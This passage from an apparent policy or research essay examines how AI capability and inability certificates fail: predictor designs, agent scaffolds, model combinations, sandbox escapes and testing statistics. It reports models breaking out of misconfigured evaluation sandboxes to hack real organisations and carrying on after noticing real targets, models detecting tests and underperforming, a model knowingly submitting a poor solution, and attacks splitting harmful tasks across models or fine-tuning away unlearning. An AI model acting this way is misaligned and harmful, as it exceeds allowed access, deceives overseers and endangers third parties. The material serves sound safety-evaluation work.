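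The first, contextualisation, uses software to rewrite most text in the data as a record of who said what, so "the Earth is flat" becomes a statement that a certain society made in a certain year. Only measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would count as facts. The predictor then has to explain why people say things, which makes it less likely to imitate them. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out in *The Scientist AI* that flooding the internet with flat-Earth claims would teach such a system more about the people making them, but would not necessarily lead it to treat the claims as true.

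The other condition, consequence-invariance, requires that training never reward the predictor for what its answers cause. If a forecast that a bank will fail starts a run on the bank, the failure must not count in the forecast's favour. Developers also could not choose between saved versions of the model by comparing how accurate their predictions proved after release, though they could add those outcomes to the training data for a later model as ordinary observations.

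A separate component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements that might help with a question, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. The surrounding software also uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of a harm the designers have named. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the software returns no prediction.

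The software measures the increase in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the risk were 1% without the answer and 30% with it, the increase would be about 3.7. A rise from one in a million to one in 10,000 would be a larger increase, about 4.6, so the test can catch a large relative increase in the risk of a very rare disaster.

Bengio and colleagues then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the named harm by more than a set amount despite the guardrail:

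*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

When randomly initialised networks are grouped by how far their predictions are from the ideal ones, *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines once *C* and *R* are in place, but the result depends on both being small, and nobody can calculate either. To show why *R* should be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot. The predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before the chatbot could seriously harm them all. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They say that the theorem does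 not assume independence, which matters because a single mistaken rule about what is safe could produce all 10,000 errors. They argue that such systematic errors must also be rare and that training does not directly encourage them, which is plausible but is not part of the proof.

Researchers could show that *R* is too large by training many predictors and finding dangerous ones among those with similar accuracy, but finding none would not prove that *R* is small. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current research direction.

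There is much less experimental work. LawZero's research page lists one experiment, on existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was, and the models often answered perfectly. Because developers use one of these disturbances in training, a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. The experiment provides useful evidence about this danger, but it does not test the Scientist AI design, which LawZero has yet to demonstrate in a trained system.

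### How a predictor could become an agent

A predictor has to forecast what people and other AI systems will do, which may require something close to their reasoning. To predict a chess grandmaster's next move, a network may have to search for strong moves itself. Critics therefore worry that a good predictor of agents would contain agents. Bengio and colleagues reply that a model can represent a goal without adopting it, and that contextualisation makes the model treat other people's goals as things to explain. They also expect the Explainer to expose hidden planning, because its statements have to contribute to the prediction. They concede that a network could contain information that never appears in its explanations, so this protection is only partial.

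A system that only answers questions can also change the world through its answers. Suppose a bank would have a 90% chance of failing if the system announced 90%, because customers would panic, but only a 5% chance if it announced 5%. Either forecast would be accurate once announced. LawZero's solution is to ask the predictor what would happen after each possible announcement and let separate software choose which one to make. The software might choose 5% because that would do less harm. This still steers events, but it does so by rules that people can inspect and change. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these what-if questions is an open problem.

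Consequence-invariance rules out only some hidden steering. Bengio and colleagues analyse a case in which predictions push a number up or down. The two directions are equivalent before anyone makes a prediction, so a predictor that meets their formal condition must treat them as mirror images. It cannot always push the number towards +5, because it would have to push equally towards −5. It could still push the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

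Reinforcement learning on long tasks is a more practical difficulty. It rewards a model for bringing about a result, which often involves getting around obstacles. Bengio and colleagues therefore exclude it from the predictor's training. A separate component could learn which searches or tools to use, but only by being rewarded for more accurate predictions. These restrictions preserve their argument but give up the method that helped make today's best models good at long tasks. Nobody has shown that a predictor with carefully written software around it can match those models.

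The most direct way to turn a predictor into an agent is to ask it for plans. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve a goal, then have other software carry out the answers. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should accept only factual questions and refuse questions about how agents behave. But a user could describe 1,000 possible plans without mentioning an agent, ask how likely each is to succeed, and choose the best. The guardrail would then have to recognise the harmful plans, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that such a filter cannot reliably block every harmful request.

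Predictors already help developers build agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to simulate the digital environments where agents work. Its developers use it to improve agents, either by running it as a separate simulator or by combining prediction and decision-making in one model.

### What agents have to know

A theorem about agents helps to explain why this step is so short. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each with up to *n* steps. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. They prove that anyone who can observe its choices can work out how its environment behaves, with an error of at most:

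√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a particular result. An observer estimates *P* by offering the agent a series of either-or goals. Each choice indicates which goal the agent is more likely to achieve, and this narrows down *P*. If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for an agent that can handle 51 steps and 0.05 for one that can handle 201. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method worked well on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

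Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent trained for long tasks must learn an accurate model of the world. Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception, because they can choose perfectly without revealing anything about how their environment works. The original proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot.

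The theorem does not prove that every world model is an agent, so it is not an argument against Scientist AI. It also does not prove that an agent uses its model to plan. But Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough to work out good actions for any well-defined goal. A predictor of this kind would therefore already contain the knowledge that an agent needs, even if it did not act on its own, and a user could supply the goal in one sentence.

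### Restricting an agent's permissions

Companies that want a less autonomous system today usually take an agent and limit what it can do. They can keep it in a sandbox, or have other software hold back its actions until a person approves them. They can also apply least privilege, which means giving it only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that files invoices might be able to read one email folder and write draft entries in the accounts, but not make payments.

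| Design | Why the system does not act alone | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor without goals | Training never rewarded it for bringing anything about | Fine-tuning with rewards, or software that asks for plans and executes them |
| Sandbox | Its actions affect only a closed environment | An outside connection, or a flaw in the barrier |
| Least privilege | It lacks the access it would need | A new tool or password |
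| Required approval | Other software waits for a person | Automatic approval, or a person who approves everything |

A restricted agent lacks permission to act but may still be disposed to, unlike a predictor without goals. This difference matters most when the restrictions fail. Sandboxes sometimes have flaws, and an agent that has learned to get around obstacles may treat a missing password as another obstacle. If Scientist AI, a proposed predictor without goals, worked as intended, it would have no goal that an exposed password could help it achieve.

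Permissions are much easier to check than goals because an inspector can read and test the code that sets them. They also let a company keep an agent's skills and relax the limits one task at a time, so they suit commercial products better than a new kind of model that nobody has yet trained at scale.

The two approaches can work together. A predictor estimates the risk of each action, and other software blocks the agent if the risk is too high. This offers no protection once somebody has stolen or downloaded the agent's weights. A stolen predictor would still have no goals of its own, but the thief could give it a goal by asking it for plans.

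## How scaffolding, tools and combinations restore the missing property

A model that only answers questions becomes an agent when somebody writes software that acts on its answers. The weights stay the same, so everything a certifier established about the model alone remains true, but the system can now do things that the model could not. Tools and other models can similarly restore missing breadth.

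### The agent loop

Suppose a shop's website has stopped taking orders. A chatbot can list the likely causes, but the owner has to check them. With scaffolding, the same model can do the checking:

1. The software sends the model the goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model replies with one proposed step, such as reading the website's error log.
3. The software carries out the step.
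4. The software adds the result to the record and asks the model for the next step.
5. The loop stops when the model reports that it has finished, or when it reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the model's part of this as:

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *c*(*s*ₜ))

Here *s*ₜ is everything the system has stored by step *t*, *c* is the software's rule for choosing what to give the model, π is the model, and *a*ₜ is the action it proposes. The software then uses the result to update *s*ₜ. The model itself retains nothing between steps, but it can still work on one job for hours because the software supplies stored information at each step.

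A scaffold can be very short. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) describes a coding scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, that has roughly 100 lines of code. With Claude Opus 4.5, it solved 76.8% of a standard set of programming problems, compared with 77.6% for a much more elaborate scaffold. Nobody can realistically keep such a short program from people who already have the model.

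OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025, brought the loop to many more people. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps and works with many models. *Governance by Design* (2026) estimated from downloads and web traffic that it had at least two million monthly users by March 2026. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that more than 360,000 people had bookmarked the project on the code-sharing site GitHub by May.

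Unlike a plain chatbot, OpenClaw keeps a lasting memory and can use its owner's files, email and online accounts. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes how OpenClaw's main agent can start other agents to help it. The agent can also install new skills from a marketplace or rewrite its own code. A language model never begins anything by itself, but OpenClaw's documentation describes a "heartbeat", a timer that by default starts a new turn every 30 minutes.

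A company that sells its model as an assistant that acts only on request can't guarantee that the model will be used that way. If it notices customers connecting the model to a program that makes it act without a user's request, it can refuse them service. It can't stop them this way if the weights are open, because customers can run the model themselves.

### Small gains in reliability

If each step of an agent's job succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ:

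| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Somebody who asks a chatbot single questions would hardly notice its accuracy improving from 99% to 99.9%. For an agent, the same improvement on each step raises the chance of finishing a 100-step job from 37% to 90%, and increases the length of job it finishes half the time from 69 steps to 693.

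The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that one failure doesn't make another more or less likely, and that a single failure ruins the job. In practice, failures tend to cluster. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half its jobs and fails at 2% of steps on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes about 57% of 100-step jobs instead of 37%.

Error correction makes a larger difference. If an agent makes mistakes at a rate *e* and repairs a share *r* of them, the rate of lasting mistakes is *e*(1 − *r*). An agent that fails at 1% of steps but repairs nine failures in ten has a lasting error rate of 0.1%, so it completes about 90% of 100-step jobs, as would an agent that made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none. Error correction works well in programming, because a failed test shows the agent that something is wrong. In other work, the agent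 may be unable to undo a mistake, such as paying the wrong person, or may never notice it, such as misreading a contract.

Scaffolding can improve error correction. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared a plain loop with two scaffolds that make the model plan first, one of which also makes it review its progress. On the harder tasks, agents in these scaffolds recovered more often from mistakes made partway through, while using fewer tools. The model still has to detect a mistake and respond to it, so Zhang and colleagues seem to go too far in treating error recovery as a property of the software alone. In tests by METR (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan to the end, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

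A developer who argues that a model is safe because it makes too many mistakes to work alone is relying on a narrow margin. One extra checking step in the software may catch enough of those mistakes to remove that margin, even before users trust it with more.

### How much scaffolding adds

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), writing before most of today's agents existed, tried to express improvements from tools and scaffolding in a common unit. Their paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculates a "compute-equivalent gain". If a model with a web browser does as well as a model without one that took five times as much computing power to train, the browser's gain is 5.

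| Addition | Gain on a favourable test | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | More than 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Retrieval of similar text | More than 43 | Less than 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
| Agent that gives subtasks to copies of itself | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |

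Davidson and colleagues compared published results and ran no experiments of their own. Those results often gave only a lower bound, and each gain applies to particular tests. A calculator, for example, improves a model's arithmetic but not its poetry. The first three additions also involved a little fine-tuning, so only the agent relied on scaffolding alone. Even so, the figures show why limiting training compute only weakly limits what the finished system can do.

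More recent studies that test the same model in different scaffolds appear to disagree. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a difficult programming test in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. They also cite the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), where GPT-5 solved 46% of a small set of programming problems in a scaffold designed for such work and 12% in a general-purpose one.

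Starace found a gap of 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder general-assistant tasks. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. One scaffold, a plain loop, had slightly different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. Among the three Anthropic models, the strongest gained the most on these tasks, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

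Other comparisons found very little difference between scaffolds. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. No scaffold was consistently the best. On their larger set of tasks, eight of the 12 differences they measured were within five points. On the hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered about as many results as rerunning the same one. Exceptions included one model that scored 14 points higher in one scaffold than in another. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in results, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. METR likewise found that neither Claude Code nor Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, clearly beat METR's own general-purpose scaffolds.

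Some of the larger score gaps probably come from faulty connections between a scaffold and a test. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that the effect of changing scaffolds also depends on the task. Models ranked in a similar order across scaffolds on a test of reproducing research, but in very different orders on a web-browsing test. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude beat GPT on one test in one of four scaffolds and lost in the other three, by as much as 30 points. A result from one scaffold is therefore not a reliable upper limit on what a model could do in another.

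Nearly all the recent studies compare one working agent with another, not an agent with a chatbot. Small differences between agents are more worrying than large ones for anyone who wants a model to stay passive. If only an elaborate scaffold could turn a model into a good agent, the model's developer could keep that scaffold secret. The small differences suggest that, at least for programming, almost any competent agent loop is enough.

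A good scaffold can still make an agent much cheaper to run. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed data from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and found cases in which switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Toh and Jain argue that a developer's evaluation of an open-weight model does not carry over to versions that other people make from it, including those made by wrapping it in an agent with tools.

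### Searching for what a model does not know

Tools can also restore generality. In retrieval, software looks for passages relevant to a request and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use facts that were not in its training data. An agent with a web browser can search for them itself.

Liu and Han wanted to test whether models could repair faults in real software, but the repairs were already public. In early runs with internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked internet access at the network level.

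A search tool could likewise supply knowledge that a developer has removed, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt. This works only if the information is public and the model can find and understand it. A company that hosts the model can filter the search results, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can connect an unfiltered search engine.

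Search restores facts more easily than skills. Reading about chess does not make a weak player strong, but a model that plays badly can call a chess program and pass on its moves. Written instructions can also restore some skills. Some scaffolds include documents that explain how to do a particular kind of job, and a capable general model can follow them without any training in that job. A certificate that a model lacks some knowledge or skill should therefore specify which tools the model had when the certifier tested it.

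### Combining models that are each safe

A second model can supply what the first one lacks. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a highly capable model that refused harmful requests with one that accepted them but was not capable enough to fulfill them. They divided harmful tasks so that the strong model did only difficult, harmless parts, while the weak model did the easy parts that the strong one would have refused.

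In one task, models had to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, although neither managed more than about 3% alone. Splitting the task but giving every part to the same model made almost no difference, so the gain came from combining the two models. Other pairs gained less. Two of the weaker models already succeeded about a quarter of the time alone, and with help they reached at most 50% and 31% respectively.

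We can infer little about current systems from the exact rates, because the models are old, the programming questions were artificial, and another language model judged the results, but the reasoning still applies. The strong model was safe because it was disposed to refuse harmful requests, and the weak model was safe because it was unable to carry them out, so combining them supplied what each lacked. The strong model never broke its own rules, so making it refuse harmful requests more reliably would not have helped. Replacing either model with a better one generally raised success rates.

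This is a problem for certificates that cover one model at a time. A model that was safe alongside everything available in January may be part of a dangerous pair by June because another company has released a new model. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend testing combinations for as long as a model is in use.

### General systems made of narrow parts

A collection of narrow systems can be general even if no single part is. Suppose 100 services each do one kind of task, such as translating documents, reading X-rays or booking flights. A certifier tests each service outside its declared scope and correctly finds that it can do nothing else. But a program that sends each request to the right service would handle all 100 kinds of task.

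It could also chain services together, using the output of one as the input to the next. There are 9,900 possible chains of two different services and 970,200 of three, too many for any certifier to test. Many would be useless, but one that combines a molecule designer with a laboratory ordering service could be far more dangerous than either service alone.

Such a collection would be broad but unable to learn, so it could not do a new kind of task until somebody added a service for it. That limit disappears if one of the services creates other services, as in Eric Drexler's proposal to replace a general agent with many separate services. The limit is also weak in OpenClaw, whose agents can add skills while they run.

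Anthony Aguirre accepts that a system can be more general than its parts, and sees this as an opportunity. In *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes combining AI models with ordinary software in systems that people can monitor and understand. Some parts might be black boxes, but none would be close to AGI. Only the combined system would be both highly general and highly capable, and it would remain "strictly controllable".

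For this to work, people would have to make the important decisions, and any part that acted alone would need guaranteed limits on what it could do. The parts would also have to communicate in a form that people can read, even where a less readable form would be more efficient. Aguirre concedes that such systems might take more engineering work than training one enormous network, but he expects limits on computing power to make the extra work worthwhile.

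OpenClaw shows how easily a composite system can fail to meet these conditions. It has separate parts, and much of what passes between them is ordinary text. But the part that decides what to do can be one of the most capable general models available, and it may work while the owner is asleep. A composite system needs a part that interprets each request and chooses the services, and a general language model is the easiest way to build it.

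A more controllable design would use a fixed program to pass information along a short list of approved routes, such as from the X-ray reader to a doctor and then to the appointment system. People could inspect every route, but the system would be much less flexible because it couldn't create a new one for an unusual request. Aguirre's reply is therefore plausible for systems whose designers accept that loss, but it doesn't show that narrow parts make a narrow whole.

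### When isolation fails

Guaranteed limits on an autonomous system usually depend on what it can reach, and so on how someone has set up the network. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. An outside company had built the exercises as closed simulations. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

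The mistake went unnoticed for months. The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic began looking only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents. By late July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by these incidents, and neither had detected the intrusion. In August, staff found a fourth incident, the one from January, in records that the first search had missed.

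During those months, anyone who read the instructions would have concluded that the models had no internet access, but the instructions did not enforce that restriction. Testing every possible route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the runs as they happened, could have revealed the open connection.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. In the case that worried it most, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems installed. Another model stopped when it realised its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Isolation was the main protection because the models were running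 without the usual safeguards against hacking. When it failed, the models' own dispositions were a poor substitute.

OpenAI's models had escaped differently, by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an isolated environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions online. Models thus gained access to the outside world through a mistake, a software flaw and a deliberate choice, without any change to their weights. A certificate that relies on isolation must be based on tests of the actual connection, and it is no longer reliable once somebody changes the set-up.

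## What tests can show about absence

An inspector who reaches the internet from inside a sandbox has proved that the sandbox leaks, but 300 failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it is secure, because the next one might succeed. Likewise, in tests for hacking skill or knowledge of pathogens, one success proves that the system has the ability, but failures only put an upper bound on how often it is likely to succeed, and only if the tests resemble what users and attackers will do.

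### Counting clean trials

Suppose that a model does something dangerous with probability *p* each time it has the chance, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
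| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | Just under 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | Just under one in a million |

Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many trials. If the behaviour occurs once, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs roughly 470 trials instead of 300 to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

Whether a limit is low enough depends on how often people use the system and how bad one failure would be. If a chatbot answers ten million questions a day, a failure rate just under one in a million allows almost ten failures a day. That might be tolerable for rude answers, but not for working instructions for a weapon.

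### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

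Repairing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem, because the remaining faults are rarer and take longer to find. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the first six repairs and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Testing takes much less time when a system rarely receives an input and each test runs quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected time falls to 1.3 years. AI agents are closer to the opposite case, since one trial of a long task may take hours and somebody may then have to judge the result.

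In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester with no prior opinion should conclude from a clean record. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *s* hours without one is:

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 10% chance of another 9,000. To have a 50% chance of a billion more clean hours, a tester must first observe a billion.

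The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. Road accidents kill about 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

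A larger fleet could cover the distance much faster. Kalra (2016) estimated in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would need six weeks, and called widespread deployment the true test. But testing cars this way puts the public at risk.

### Reasons to expect absence before testing

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that strong claims need strong evidence from sources other than testing. Suppose a tester thinks that a model either cannot do a task or succeeds 1% of the time. If the tester was 50% confident beforehand that the model cannot do it, 300 trials without a success should raise that confidence to about 95%. If the tester started at 10%, the same trials should raise it to only about 69%. A December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, makes this point about Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses only the miles a car has driven. The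 many precautions developers take before a car reaches the road greatly affect how much confidence a safe record can justify.

Before any testing, there is a very strong reason to expect that AlphaFold cannot plan a network attack. The program produces protein structures, so nobody needs thousands of trials to establish that it lacks this ability. A developer who filtered hazardous biology out of a general model's training data has a weaker reason to expect the model to lack that knowledge. A tester of an ordinary chatbot has no such reason, because the chatbot may have learned something about almost any subject.

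A developer's good record provides little assurance about its next project. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, a development method that has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects has an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of succeeding in the next. Detailed safety analyses are also less reliable than they look. In the 2025 talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini described how often expensive analyses have wrongly supported claims that accidents were extremely improbable.

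### When clean trials mislead

The 3/*n* limit applies only to the conditions the testers sampled. Suppose one conversation in 50 is in a language the testers never tried, and the model's safeguards always fail in that language. The testers could run a million trials without a failure and report a limit of three in a million, even though the true failure rate was 2%. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to test software in one setting and predict its reliability in another. AI developers have this problem whenever somebody else builds an agent with a model designed for chat.

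Repeated trials may not be independent either. METR found that a model always succeeded at some tasks of a given length and always failed at others. Running 300 attempts at one task therefore provides much less evidence than running one attempt at each of 300 tasks, and a tester who counts every rerun as an independent trial will report a limit that is far too low.

The limit is even less relevant when someone is deliberately looking for a failure. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards might be so unusual that it would never turn up in a random sample, but an attacker can search for it, use it every time and then publish it. Testers cannot try every prompt first, because there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*). Even without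 a clever search, an attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

Developers can add a second safeguard, but it is risky to estimate how often both will fail by multiplying their failure rates. If a filter and a monitor each miss less than 1% of attacks, multiplying gives a chance below one in 10,000 that both miss an attack, but this assumes their mistakes are unrelated. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them. Similarly, an attack that is hard for a filter to recognise may well be hard for a monitor too.

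### Bringing out hidden abilities

When testing for an ability, the more serious difficulty is that the tester may prompt the model poorly. A model can fail a task thousands of times with a poor prompt and still be able to do it with a better one, so repeated failure doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it performs well on the prompts it receives, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. A prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French dictionary is not, because it supplies much of the ability. Nobody can try every reasonable prompt, so possession is much easier to prove than to rule out.

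Hidden abilities are hard to study in real cases because nobody knows in advance what they are. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. One model wrote good programs with the password, but without it wrote code like that of a model with a seventh as many weights. The researchers then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

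Fine-tuning on good examples usually recovered hidden performance. For programming and mathematics, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Examples from one part of a subject often unlocked the rest, and training on mathematics could help unlock programming, even when the two had different passwords.

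The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Examples from a mediocre model improved performance, but it usually stayed well below what the password produced, however many examples the researchers added. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which brought out dangerous abilities by fine-tuning on examples from an earlier Claude.

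Reinforcement learning can work without good examples if there is a way to recognise a good answer, but it was less reliable. It recovered most of the programming ability because the locked model sometimes wrote a correct program by accident, which training could then reward. In mathematics, the locked model imitated such a poor student that it almost never got an answer right, so there was little to reward.

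These results are encouraging for models that are weaker than human experts, since experts can write the examples. They are much less encouraging for a model whose hidden ability exceeds everyone's, because nobody could demonstrate the task. The experiment may also make elicitation look easier than it is. The researchers trained the hidden skill to a high standard before locking it, so it was probably easier to elicit than a naturally hidden skill would be. Small models that learned the password from the start of their training took two to four times as many examples to unlock. Models may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before.

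### Testing a modified model

Prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a better prompt may always exist. Che and colleagues proposed estimating an upper bound by changing the model itself, either by fine-tuning it or by disturbing its internal activity. If the model still cannot do a task after these changes, a prompt alone will probably not succeed either.

They tried this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, produced using eight unlearning methods meant to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. They attacked each version in 11 ways, five that used only prompts and six that modified the model. The table gives scores on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gets about 25%.

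| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting (circuit breaking) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all of the knowledge. Modifying the model showed that most of it was still easy to recover, which fits other evidence that light fine-tuning undoes unlearning. TAR was much more robust, but it damaged the model so badly that its output often lacked fluency.

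The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK's AI Security Institute then tried a private prompt attack that most of the researchers had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. These results are strong for a method that used no more than 128 examples, but they are not a guarantee. Fine-tuning underestimated the private attack on the other five models, and on the original model the best prompt did better than any modification. All 65 models were also versions of one small model.

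In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini identified a weakness in the comparison with a bridge. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 20, because weight is a single quantity and more of it is always worse. Software has no such scale, and can fail on an unusual combination of ordinary inputs after handling inputs that seemed harsher. Fine-tuning was a harsher test than prompting in most of the cases that Che and colleagues tried, but there is no theoretical guarantee that it always will be.

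If a model succeeds at a task after fine-tuning, the training may have taught it something new, so the result does not prove that a user could get the same answers from the original. If it fails even after good fine-tuning, that is much better evidence of inability than a failed prompt. Someone certifying an open-weight model doesn't need to separate hidden abilities from easily taught ones, because its users can fine-tune it too. Testers still need to agree on which modifications to try. *TamperBench* puts many of them in one toolkit, including harmless fine-tuning and attacks in several languages, so that testers can compare models under the same conditions.

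None of these experiments covers an agent's tools or scaffolding, which can supply abilities the model lacks. A tester has to add tools and scaffolding separately, and there are many combinations of these with fine-tuning to try.

### Building an inability argument

An inability argument is a way of organising all this evidence. It claims that a system is acceptably safe because it could not cause the harm in question even if nobody restricted it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the general structure. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, apply it to hacking in enough detail for a developer to follow. A complete argument has these parts:

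1. **A specific claim.** "The model poses no cyber risk" is too vague to test. Goemans and colleagues' example is that the model cannot help a technical person with no hacking expertise perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The claim has to hold without refusals, filters or monitoring. If it depends on them, it is a control argument instead.
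2. **A list of ways to cause harm.** Each entry combines an attacker, a method and a target. The developer concentrates on the easiest attacks, on the theory that a model that cannot help with those will not help with harder ones. Nobody can list kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so the developer has to monitor for them after release.
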